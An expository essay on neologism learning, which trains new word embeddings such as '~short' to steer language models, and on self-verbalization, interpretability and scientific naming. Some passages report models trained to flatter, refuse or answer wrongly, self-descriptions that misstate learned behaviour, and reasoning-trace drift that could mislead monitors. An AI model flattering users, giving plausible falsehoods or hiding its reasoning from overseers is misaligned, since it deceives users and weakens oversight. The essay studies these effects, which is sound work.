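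They also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Apart from race, nobody mentioned appearance. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Yet their guesses about who had gone to jail were about as accurate as the network's. The staff's guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in decisions, the network's explained 1.66%, and the two together explained 3.38%, slightly more than their sum. If that holds in a sample larger than 360 guesses, experienced staff and the network were using almost entirely different information, so each could learn from the other.

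"Heavy-faced" was therefore a discovery, but not a machine-only concept. The people who rated the mug shots could apply the word without any lessons, so they already had the concept, but they didn't know it was connected with judges' decisions. The retinal features are similar, since any ophthalmologist knows what a longer blood vessel is. In both cases the machine led people to a new fact about something they could already describe. Such a fact is valuable, but it is easier to teach than a concept people lack.

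### A name that mathematicians coined

As of October 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case in biology or medicine of specialists adopting a new word for an idea they found inside a model. The closest example is from mathematics. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that describes its algebraic structure, from measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. Nobody had expected the signature and the geometry to be closely connected.

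The team measured how strongly the prediction responded to each input and found that three numbers mattered most. These are a length, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, μ, which together describe two curves on a surface surrounding the knot. The mathematicians combined them into the real part of λ/μ, which they called the "natural slope". It is usually close to twice the signature. They found counterexamples to their first conjecture about this relationship, then corrected it and proved the new version.

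Here the mathematicians learned something new, used it in a proof and coined a term for it, "natural slope". They got only a hint from the network that three numbers were important, and worked out the ratio themselves. The term also has an advantage over "well-groomed" because it names a formula, so two people who apply it to the same knot will get the same answer.

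## How is a new word taught to a language model?

Hewitt and colleagues teach language models new words without defining them. They use the word in ordinary requests, supply the kind of answer it should lead to, and adjust the word's embedding until the model gives such answers. They call this neologism learning. They ran three small trials in the position paper. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested the method on more concepts and on several words at once in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), which they presented at ICLR in 2026.

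### A word with one trainable embedding

To teach a model a new word for requesting short answers, the researchers first add an item to the model's vocabulary and label it, for example, "~short". The label is only for people, because the model works with the item's embedding. This embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".

Researchers then put the new word into prompts. For example, they add "Give me a ~short answer." to the question "How do I get promoted?" Each prompt comes with two responses, a preferred one that has the intended quality and a rejected one that lacks it. The rejected response is usually what the model would write by default.

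During training, the model calculates how probable each response is, given the prompt. The training procedure then works backwards through the layers to find how each number in the new embedding should change to make the preferred response more probable. The layers' own weights stay frozen. In Mistral 7B, which has about seven billion parameters, training a new word changes only 4,096 numbers.

Hewitt and colleagues appeal to an old idea in linguistics, that the contexts in which a word occurs define its meaning. A child hears "short" in thousands of different sentences, about hair, queues and tempers. But in the basic method, "~short" always occurs in the same sentence and only the questions and responses vary, so it may not work as an adjective in other sentences.

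### What the training minimises

For one example, let C be the change since the start of training in the natural logarithm of the preferred response's probability, and let R be the same change for the rejected response. Training adjusts the embedding to reduce the average of

−ln σ(β(C − R)) − ln σ(βC),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.2 in the position paper, sets how soon further gains stop mattering.

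The first term falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, which can happen even while both become less probable. Hewitt and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in early trials, and the model's text deteriorated. The second term prevents this by rewarding a rise in the preferred response's probability.

At the start, C and R are both zero and the loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. If training brings C to 5 and R to −5, the two terms are 0.13 and 0.31, and the loss falls to 0.44. If C falls to −5 and R to −15, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is still 10, so the first term is again 0.13. But the second term is now 1.31, which brings the loss to 1.44, higher than at the start.

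In both of their papers, Hewitt and his co-authors print a plus sign where the formula should subtract the original model's preference between the two responses. This is probably a misprint, since the position paper describes the subtraction in words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) print the minus sign in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*.

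### Why nothing changes when the word is absent

If a prompt doesn't contain "~short", the model never looks up its embedding, and every other parameter is the same as before training. The new word could then affect the output only by taking a share of the probability when the model chooses what to write next. Hewitt and colleagues prevent this by fixing the new word's probability at zero, so the model responds to ordinary prompts exactly as the original does.

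Methods that change the layers offer no such guarantee. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights but adds small trainable matrices to some layers, which then affect every prompt. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) uses an invented vocabulary to compare LoRA with training only the new words' embeddings. LoRA made several models worse at predicting ordinary text from Wikipedia, while training only the embeddings did no harm, as its design guarantees. This matters to anyone who wants to add words to a model that other people are already using.

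Researchers were training input embeddings for frozen models before neologism learning. In 2021, Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant trained "soft prompts", a few embeddings that go in front of every input for a particular task and aren't meant to be read or used in a sentence. A neologism is also a trained embedding, but the user decides when to include it and what to write around it.

A closer precedent comes from image generation. In 2022, Rinon Gal and colleagues took three to five photographs of an object, such as a toy, and trained the embedding of a "pseudo-word" for it without changing the image generator. A user could then include the pseudo-word in an ordinary request for a painting of that toy. Their pseudo-words mostly stood for individual objects or artistic styles, whereas Hewitt and colleagues want words for qualities of a response.

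An embedding can also hold much more information than a word normally conveys. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) describe earlier experiments, some of them their own, in which a single trained embedding made a frozen model reproduce a long text exactly. So a new word that reliably produces the right behaviour may contain something closer to compressed instructions than to the kind of concept words usually express.

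### Three trials on a small model

For the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They took their questions from LIMA, a public collection of varied requests.

The first word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words." Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model than Gemma, wrote the preferred responses. The researchers told it how many words to add or remove until the length was right, and used its first attempts as the rejected responses. Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. The limits were still given in plain English, so the new word meant roughly "really keep to the following length".

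The longer answers were not necessarily better. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, ordinary Gemma fell 344 words short. With the new word, it reached the target, partly by adding tips, a troubleshooting section and a conclusion. But the longer recipe contradicted its own warning against too much sugar by using two cups of sugar with one cup of mascarpone.

The second word was for variety. Gemini wrote several different responses to each question, and Gemma learned to prefer the latest response to the one before it. The researchers tested the word on a guessing game in which the right answer is a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries. Ordinary Gemma had about a 20% chance after 100 tries, because it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and the answer is one of those two numbers 22% of the time. With the new word,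 Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply. It would be useful to know how much Gemma would have improved if asked for its "second response" in ordinary words.

The third word stands for what Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one, leaving out questions where all seven tied. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones.

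This is the only one of the three trials meant to get a concept out of a machine, and its evidence is weak. Gemma gives most responses a 4, so 3.8 is not unusual. The trial mainly shows that "extremely not" lowers the rating, and the same request with the English word "good" might do that too. The researchers did notice that Gemma marks down responses that dispute a question's premise, even when they are right to do so, but they could see this from the ratings without the new word.

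### Seven simple concepts and five topics

Hewitt and colleagues then moved to Gemma 3 4B, a newer and larger model. For each of seven concepts, a strong language model answered 700 LIMA questions three times with an added instruction, such as to flatter the user as much as possible. This gave 2,100 training examples per concept. The researchers tested the words on 100 other questions and calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples each word closed:

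(score with the new word − ordinary score) / (training examples' score − ordinary score).

| Concept | Measure | Ordinary answers | Training examples | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | Words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
| Short text | Words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
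| Flattery | Rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average is 92%, and without long text it would be 101%. Long text may be harder because the model has to sustain an answer for 1,500 words, and a new embedding cannot give the frozen layers an ability they lack. A score above 100% only means that the answers went further than the examples. The short answers, for instance, averaged 54 words, while the examples averaged 90, and the score doesn't measure whether answers that short were still useful.

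The preference loss accounted for part of this success. Training the words only to make the preferred responses more probable lowered the average from 92% to 70%. The score for frequent "like" fell from 103% to 30%, though the score for wrong answers improved slightly.

Hewitt and colleagues also drew five concepts at random from AxBench, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. Most were topics for the model to work into its answer, such as islands, payments or streams. In one example, an answer about getting promoted compares the reader to someone surrounded by water who cannot reach "the promotion mainland". A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, fluency and following the original request. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

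The new words scored 1.79 on average. The training examples, which were Gemma's answers to prompts with a plain description of the concept, averaged 1.82, and its answers without the concept averaged 0.11. The new words therefore did about as well as English descriptions. That is a good result for a single embedding, but it is no gain in control. Payments scored lowest, at 1.54, because the answers strayed from what the user had asked.

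### Do new words combine like ordinary ones?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expected new words to combine with each other and with the rest of the language. The words that Hewitt and colleagues trained on one sentence only partly did this. On five of the seven concepts, the words closed 101% of the gap when the request used the training sentence, but an average of 75% when it was worded differently. When a request contained two new words, the average was 52%.

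The researchers then made the training more varied, using ten wordings of the request and six negative ones, such as "Give me a not ~short answer", for which they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. The average rose to 96% for different wordings and to 76% for two words. They also trained for about ten times as many steps, so the added variety may not explain all of the improvement.

Some of the trained embeddings had become unusually long vectors, which might make them behave oddly among ordinary words, so the researchers tried penalizing any length above 1. The penalty raised the average for single words to 105% but lowered it for pairs to 54%.

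For negated requests, the score is 100% minus the percentage of the gap closed. A model that ignored the new word would score 100%, and one that responded to the word the same way regardless of context would score about zero. The model scored 76% after the basic training and 89% after the varied training. The same words had strong effects without "not", so the model was evidently taking the "not" into account.

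The most ambitious test used three words that the researchers trained together. "Short" meant a shorter answer, "numerical" meant one with more digits, and "likely" meant one with a higher average probability under Gemini than a reference answer. People can understand the definition of "likely", but they could not reliably identify such answers by reading them. The word was also hard to train. When the researchers trained it alone, the loss fell by no more than about a tenth as much as for the other words, so they gave its examples ten times the weight in the joint training.

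They compared the new words with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples (here, five) in the prompt. The table gives the success rate for each request. For requests that combine properties, this rate is the harmonic mean of the rates for the separate properties.

| Request | Five examples in the prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
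| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The new words do clearly better only on requests that include "likely", and part of that advantage may come from shorter answers. Answers to the new word for "short" met the "likely" standard 72% of the time, compared with 67% for answers to the new word for "likely". Hewitt and colleagues reasonably point out that the model doesn't write short answers whenever someone asks for likely ones, because only 4% of its answers to "numerical and likely" were short. Adding "likely" to "numerical" raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making answers shorter. But the share with enough digits fell from 97% to 77%, so the model may have made its answers more probable partly by leaving out numbers.

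Park and colleagues had more trouble combining words. They separately trained "~short" and "~kidmode" (a word for answers that suit schoolchildren) on Mistral 7B. Alone, "~kidmode" closed 69% of the gap, but together with "~short" it closed only 23%. Some of this loss is understandable, since an answer of under 50 words leaves little room for a child-friendly explanation.

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained the connecting word as well. They first trained embeddings for 15 requirements that software can check, such as writing in French, in capitals or in three sentences. They made the model's probabilities after the new item match those after the ordinary instruction, instead of using rejected responses. They then froze these embeddings and trained one more, a new "and", on pairs of requirements.

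The test pairs included at least one requirement that was absent from the new "and"'s training. With the model Qwen3-8B, answers satisfied both requirements 76.9% of the time, compared with 66.4% using the embedding of the English word "and" and 62.1% using no joining word. For three requirements, the rates were 59.5%, 47.1% and 33.2%, in the same order. Training had never used the new "and" to join three requirements, so it had learned something general about combining them. But the lower scores with the English "and" show that new words do not automatically work with the grammar a model already has. Changing the order of three requirements shifted the success rate by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for ordinary instructions.

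### Is it better than asking in plain English?

For most of these concepts, people can already ask for what they want in ordinary words. Park and colleagues compared "~short" with the instruction that had produced its training examples, and the answers were almost the same length, averaging 53.0 words with the new word and 54.7 with the instruction. For "~kidmode", the instruction did better, scoring 6.9 out of 10 against 6.1 for the new word. When a language model rated the answers for accuracy and relevance, the new words did slightly better than the instructions, but most differences were small.

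Park and colleagues also compared the new words with LoRA, which trained 3.4 million numbers instead of 4,096. The new words came closer to the training examples, but the researchers used the same settings for both methods without tuning them for LoRA. Their LoRA model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which a well-tuned one should not do. LoRA took only about 60% longer for each pass through the data, despite training over 800 times as many numbers, because both methods have to run calculations through the whole model.

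Radevski and colleagues report that their trained embeddings combine requirements better than instructions do, but the advantage depends on the model. On new pairs, the embeddings scored 5.1 points higher than instructions for Qwen3-8B and 2.6 points higher for one Llama model. They were within a point of instructions for four other models and 2.5 points behind for Gemma 3 4B. Using both together gave the best result on six of the seven models and raised Gemma from 39.9% to 49.5%. Trained words may therefore be more useful as a supplement to instructions than as a replacement.

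Steering the model by adding vectors to its activations, much as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, met both requirements in only 0.5% of new pairs and often produced broken text. Merging separate LoRA adaptations met both in 44.8%. Activation steering may be poorly suited to controlling exact word counts and capital letters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would handle flattery or tone.

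A language model can also learn a new word from definitions. Sastre and Rosá had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes give. They replaced "hallucinations" with a new word, then trained the new word's embedding to help Llama 3.1 8B predict the text. Telling the model not to generate the new word reduced false answers to 1,000 factual questions from 28.7% to 21.9%. It also reduced correct answers from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" instead reduced false answers further, to 19.1%, with a similar side effect.

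The new word's brevity helped more in a second task, in which the model had to act as a language teacher, repeating a pupil's sentence in correct form and then asking another question. The model was more likely to neglect the other instructions, such as asking the question, when its prompt contained the full set of definitions than when it contained the new word.

Training may not be necessary for stronger models. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a new word's use in the prompt, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and tested five of the seven simple concepts. Gemma 3 4B closed only 46% of the gap this way, compared with about 100% after training. Without training, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86%. Both did poorly only on the concept of wrong answers, where they closed about 40%. People who can send text to a model but cannot access its embeddings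 can also use this method. Training is still useful when a few examples cannot convey the concept. For "likely", five examples in the prompt worked much less well than training, but that comparison used only Gemma.

### Reading a word without being able to write it

In both papers, Hewitt and his co-authors block the model from writing the new word, so a user can write "~short" in a prompt but the model can't use it in a reply. This is a serious limitation for a shared language, because a machine that has a useful concept should be able to use the word for it when the concept applies. Hewitt and his co-authors expect to teach models to do this later.

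Allowing the model to output a new word isn't enough to teach it to write the word, because the training examples contain the word only in requests. Park and colleagues left "~kidmode" unblocked, and when they asked the model about it, it sometimes produced strings such as "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word.

Models can learn to produce new words, at least simple ones. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with trained embeddings for an invented noun, "wug", and its plural. When asked to continue a sentence, the model wrote "wug" after "one small" and "wugs" after "two small". It chose correctly in three of four such pairs of sentences, and in the fourth it ended the sentence after "four more", which is also grammatical. These are a few examples from the best training run, but they show that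 a trained embedding can let a model produce a new word as well as read it. Supplying a noun where the grammar requires one is much easier than recognising that a concept applies and choosing to mention it.

The trained meaning also works only in the model that learned it. Another model has different embeddings, often of a different length, so it has to learn "~short" from the examples again. People could use the same label with both models, but each model would have its own version of the concept.

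A more basic limit is that nearly all the concepts in these experiments came from people. The researchers could produce thousands of flattering answers only because they could ask for flattery in English. The experiments therefore show that a model can attach a new word to a concept people already have, which is the easier direction. Gemma's "good" and Gemini's "likely" come closer to machine concepts, because the examples came from a model's own ratings or probabilities. Even those experiments measured only whether the word changed the model's answers, and no person had to learn what it meant.

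## Can a language model explain what a new word means to it?

Once a model has learned a word from examples, people can ask it what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's answer a self-verbalization. The examples include no definition, so the model has to describe the new embedding using what it had already learned about language.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for one-sentence answers in Gemma 3 4B, then prompted the model for ten synonyms. Its output defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a made-up pronunciation, and listed "no", "absence", "void", "lack" and six similar words. Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team had wanted something like "short" or "concise" and took "lack" to be a failure.

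When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe consisted mostly of one-word sentences naming three ingredients, followed by "Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training on the new word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, an ordinary word that affects models as the new word does, though people see no link in meaning. They also ruled out a link through spelling, since "lack" shares no word pieces with "laconic" or any other synonym they could think of.

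The effect is large, but "lack" isn't the only word that shortens replies. When the researchers later put other words into the same sentence, "text" cut Gemma's replies to 17.7 sentences, "assertion" to 13.1 and "statement" to 7.0, while "record" left them at 42.8. As with "lack", few people would expect a "text answer" to be short.

People might also see a link once someone points it out, because a "lack answer" could be an answer that lacks things. Nobody asked people what they would expect, so the claim that the synonym is "machine-only" is based on the researchers' own surprise. Gemini's response doesn't show that machines in general share the synonym, because Google makes both models and may have trained them on similar data. Anyone could test this on other companies' models, since "lack" is an ordinary word that needs no training.

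Hewitt thinks "lack" describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. He may be right, but he gives examples rather than measuring tone.

### Putting the description back into the prompt

Hewitt and colleagues then made the procedure systematic. They asked Gemma for five synonyms for the new word, told it they were trying to understand its behaviour, and ended the prompt with the sentence from training, such as "Give me a ~short answer." They also wrote the start of Gemma's reply, up to where the list would begin, so that Gemma had to continue with the list.

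For longer descriptions, they gave Gemma a questionnaire with four questions, each in three versions. They asked for synonyms, a description of the responses the word leads to, the tone Gemma would use, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the 12 answers, together with Gemma's answers to nearly identical questions without the new word, and condensed them into one instruction.

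A model can easily invent a description, as the Greek etymology shows, so Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The percentages below show how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples each description closed, the same measure used for the new words themselves.

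| Concept | Embedding started from | Some synonyms Gemma gave | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy | −1% | 24% | 39% |
| Short text | accurate | exact, precise, accurate | 36% | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 2% | 5% | 32% |
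| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | single | small, tiny, little | 13% | 24% | 127% |
| Average | | | 25% | 39% | 83% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words, which averaged 92%. Two of them exceeded 100%, and capping every score at 100% lowers their average to 78%. The figure for the best synonym is generous because the researchers measured between five and ten words and then picked the best one.

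A description can be correct and still fail this test, because plug-in evaluation measures how well a phrase works as an instruction, not whether it is true. Gemma gave the synonyms a person would have chosen for the long-text word, but "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap, and "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter. Gemma writes nearly 800 words by default, and one adjective apparently does little to change that.

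### A description of wrong answers that never mentions them

A description can also pass without stating the concept. A model instructed to be factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect wrote the training examples for the wrong-answer word. When asked what such responses are like, Gemma gave three descriptions. One was "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt." The others mentioned truncated sentences, missing words, misspellings and random characters, and one compared the responses to "a digital shrug".

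Gemini's condensed instruction is to use a tone that is either enthusiastic and slightly confused or unhelpful and brief. It recommends answering with a single random word or a string of characters, and allows refusals, misspellings and bad grammar. It contains no request for a false answer, but when Gemma followed it, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its answers 9.3 out of 10 for incorrectness, compared with 7.8 for the new word and 7.6 for the training examples.

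The score was high because the rating measured only incorrectness, and a random word is about as incorrect as an answer can get. "Bicycle" and "Sydney" are both wrong answers to a question about the capital of Australia, but only "Sydney" is likely to fool anyone. Someone who relied on Gemini's description to watch for this behaviour would look for gibberish and miss a plausible falsehood.

The refusal description has the same fault. Its instructions are to adopt a rigid, detached persona and give vague or incomplete replies with odd symbols in them. They don't include declining the request, yet the description still closed 76% of the gap.

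A stricter test would also compare the answers in other respects, such as length and fluency. Researchers could also show a judge pairs of answers, one produced with the new word and one with the description, and ask which is which. If the judge can learn to tell them apart, the description doesn't capture everything the word does.

### Did Gemma describe the behaviour or display it?

Each item in the questionnaire ends with a request for the kind of answer the model was trained to give for the new word. A model that had perfectly learned the word for wrong answers should therefore describe it wrongly. Some of Gemma's replies seem to fit this pattern. After listing "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro" as synonyms, it said the answer was "big". When asked about its tone, it excitedly described a new way to measure the water in a glass, using a really big spoon. In two other replies,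 it promised to be friendly and helpful. These replies don't show whether Gemma misunderstood the word or was answering wrongly because the word called for it.

The flattery word separates the two possibilities better. When the researchers asked what flattery responses are like, Gemma once called them stilted and overly formal, and twice called them a clever or playful way to avoid a direct reply. None of these descriptions mentions praising the user, though two of the replies praised the user. Gemini's summary, which begins with an instruction to compliment the user's intelligence, closed the whole gap. Gemma mentioned admiration when asked about its tone, so it may have knowingly contributed some of this. But Gemini could have written the same instruction just from seeing so many compliments.

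Gemma's answers were full of the word "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have inferred this habit from the answers without Gemma ever describing it. One control would be to give Gemini a dozen ordinary answers produced with each new word, none of them about the word's meaning, and ask it to write an instruction based on them. If that instruction worked just as well, there would be no reason to credit Gemma's self-description.

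The word for single-sentence answers gives the best evidence that Gemma can describe what it has learned. Gemma described such responses as single, complete sentences without introductory phrases or added context, which is accurate and which it had learned only from examples. Hewitt and colleagues cite a precedent in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky bets and found that the models became more likely to describe themselves with words like "risky". Most of the descriptions in that research, though, had a fixed format or consisted of words the researchers had chosen in advance, while Gemma wrote freely.

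Gemma also said that single-sentence responses should be exact quotes, which is odd, because nothing in the training instruction asked for quotations.

### Traces of the starting word

The exact quotes may come from "accurate", which Hewitt and colleagues chose as a neutral starting point for that embedding. Many of the synonyms in the table look like synonyms of the starting word. The embedding of the short-text word started from "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms. The embedding of the word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". In one questionnaire reply about single sentences, Gemma introduced its example as an "accurate" answer.

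This connection is inferred from the published lists, but there is good reason to expect it, because training can leave unchanged any part of the original meaning that doesn't affect the training responses. That part may then appear when somebody asks for a synonym, so the self-verbalization would partly describe what the word meant before training. This can't explain all the synonyms, since the long-text word also began as "accurate" and most of its synonyms were about length.

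Starting words could also account for some of the machine-only synonyms. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of "unrivaled", since asking Gemma for an unrivaled answer makes it more flattering. The starting word "single" can mean one of a kind, which is close to "unrivaled" once some praise is added. People can follow that link too, so "unrivaled" is a weaker example than "lack".

The starting word also complicates plug-in evaluation. Asking for an "accurate" answer, using the starting word for short text, closes 27% of the gap. The first synonym, "exact", closes 36%, only nine percentage points more. For frequent "like", the best synonym is the starting word itself, "single". Researchers could train each concept from several unrelated starting words and trust only the descriptions that recur.

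### Would the description help a person?

In the evaluation, Gemma described the words, Gemini condensed the descriptions, Gemma followed them, and software or Gemini scored the results. No people took part. The results therefore show that text can transfer a behaviour from one prompt to another, but not that a person would learn the concept by reading it.

Researchers could easily test a description by giving it to people and asking them to pick out the answers that the new word had produced, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan had new people apply "well-groomed" to real mug shots. People given the wrong-answer description would probably miss many fluent falsehoods, because they would be looking for nonsense.

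That description is also easy to criticise because everyone knows what the word was supposed to mean. With a machine-only concept, nobody would have the right answer to compare it with, so the same kind of mistake could go unnoticed in a description with a high plug-in score. The "likely" word, for answers to which Gemini assigns high probability, would have been a harder and more interesting case, but the published descriptions cover only the seven simple concepts. Hewitt acknowledges that nobody has worked out when self-verbalization succeeds, and wonders whether it is less reliable for tasks that depend less on particular words.

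### When ordinary words change meaning

Models can also give private meanings to existing words without anyone training a new word. Many recent models work through a problem in a written reasoning trace before they answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes the increasingly strange language in these traces to a training method that rewards only a correct final answer. Training on worked examples in normal language keeps a model's wording close to that of the examples, but a reward for the final answer doesn't constrain the trace's wording, so it can drift into unusual grammar and vocabulary. In one of the paper's examples, the drift changes what the terms refer to as well as the style.

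A familiar word with a changed meaning is easier to misunderstand than a new one. Readers can tell that "~short" needs explaining, but they will assume that an ordinary English word in a trace has its ordinary meaning. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' worry about using human words for machine concepts, although here the model picked the word.

But an odd word in a trace could be a habit that training never removed because it did no harm, rather than a name for a new concept. Plug-in evaluation might help distinguish these cases too. Researchers could replace the word with a proposed definition halfway through a trace and let the model continue. If the model reaches the same answers with the definition but not with an unrelated phrase, the definition probably captures something the model was using. If deleting the word makes no difference, the model probably wasn't using it.

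### Which concepts can a model put into words?

Self-verbalization assumes that a model can report on whatever is guiding its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption more directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They searched activations, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for directions that make a model ready to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

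They measured how a small change in the activation at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂**h**_last / ∂**h**,

where **h** is the activation at the chosen layer and **h**_last is the last layer's activation at the same or a later point in the text. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the last layer into word scores gives one direction for each word piece in the vocabulary. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens. For example, when the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider", though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

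The lens looks for directions that affect words, so it is unsurprising that those directions affect what the model says. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about a concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

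That small part had far more effect than the remainder when the model had to name something it had silently chosen. In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the lens part of its choice for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

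The remainder may contain grammar, context and other details that are not separate concepts, so the 7% figure does not mean that models can talk about only 7% of what they know. Information can also move into the part that the model can report. In another experiment, the model continued a passage with a fixed line width and broke its lines in the right places, but no numbers showed up in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model correctly answered 46. Replacing the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

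Gurnee and colleagues could change the model's statements about the line length without changing how it used that length. Similarly, a cyclist can countersteer correctly but describe it wrongly. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a trained new word, but if the result is the same, Gemma could use the word consistently and still describe it wrongly. Plug-in evaluation would reveal the error only if the wrong description also changed the scores.

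The lens is of limited use for machine-only concepts, because it can only show concepts that match a single word piece in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as two entries. At some points the lens lists words the researchers can't interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-piece name, or something meaningful they failed to recognise.

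## How did terms such as entropy and spin enter science?

Researchers who find an unfamiliar pattern in a network have to decide whether to name it before they know what it is. Physicists faced the same decision with entropy and spin. They used both words before they could explain well what the words stood for, and kept them after changing their minds about what entropy and spin were. To understand how, we need to ask what first fixed each word's meaning.

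### Clausius's quantity before its name

In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius, who helped found thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, introduced the quantity now called internal energy but did not name it. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, named it "intrinsic energy" the following year, according to *Clausius, Rudolf* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008).

In 1854 Clausius was studying engines that take in heat, do work and return to their starting state. He considered reversible cycles, which run so gently that they could equally well run backwards. He divided each small amount of heat dQ that the engine absorbs by the absolute temperature T at which it absorbs it, counting heat given off as negative. Over a full cycle, the results add up to zero:

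∮ dQ/T = 0.

Height works the same way on a walk. The climbs and descents cancel when you get back to where you started, so every place has a definite height whichever route you take to it. Clausius's result likewise implies that a body has some quantity, S, that depends only on its present state and changes by

dS = dQ/T

when the body absorbs a little heat reversibly. For example, melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334,000 joules, and the temperature stays at 273 kelvin throughout, so S rises by 334,000/273, or about 1,220 joules per kelvin.

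The quantity also shows which way a process can run unaided. Suppose 600 joules flow from a large block at 400 kelvin to a large block at 300 kelvin. The hot block's S falls by 600/400 = 1.5 and the cold block's rises by 600/300 = 2, so the total rises by 0.5. If the heat flowed back unaided, the total would fall by 0.5, which never happens. Anyone who can measure heat and temperature can do this calculation, whatever they believe heat to be.

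Clausius did all this without the word "entropy", and the Scottish engineer William Rankine had a similar function. The name came 11 years later, in Clausius's *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations* (1865). He first considered calling S the "transformation content" of a body, but he thought important quantities should have names from the ancient languages, so that every modern language could use them unchanged. He took "entropy" from the Greek *tropē*, transformation, and made it resemble "energy" because he thought the two quantities were closely related in physical meaning, as he explains in the passage translated in *Entropy?* (2017).

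### Why "disgregation" died out

Clausius already had another new word, and for a time he seems to have preferred it. In 1862 he introduced "disgregation", the degree to which a body's particles are dispersed. A liquid has more of it than the same substance in solid form, and a gas has more still. For reversible changes he wrote

dQ/T = dH/T + dZ,

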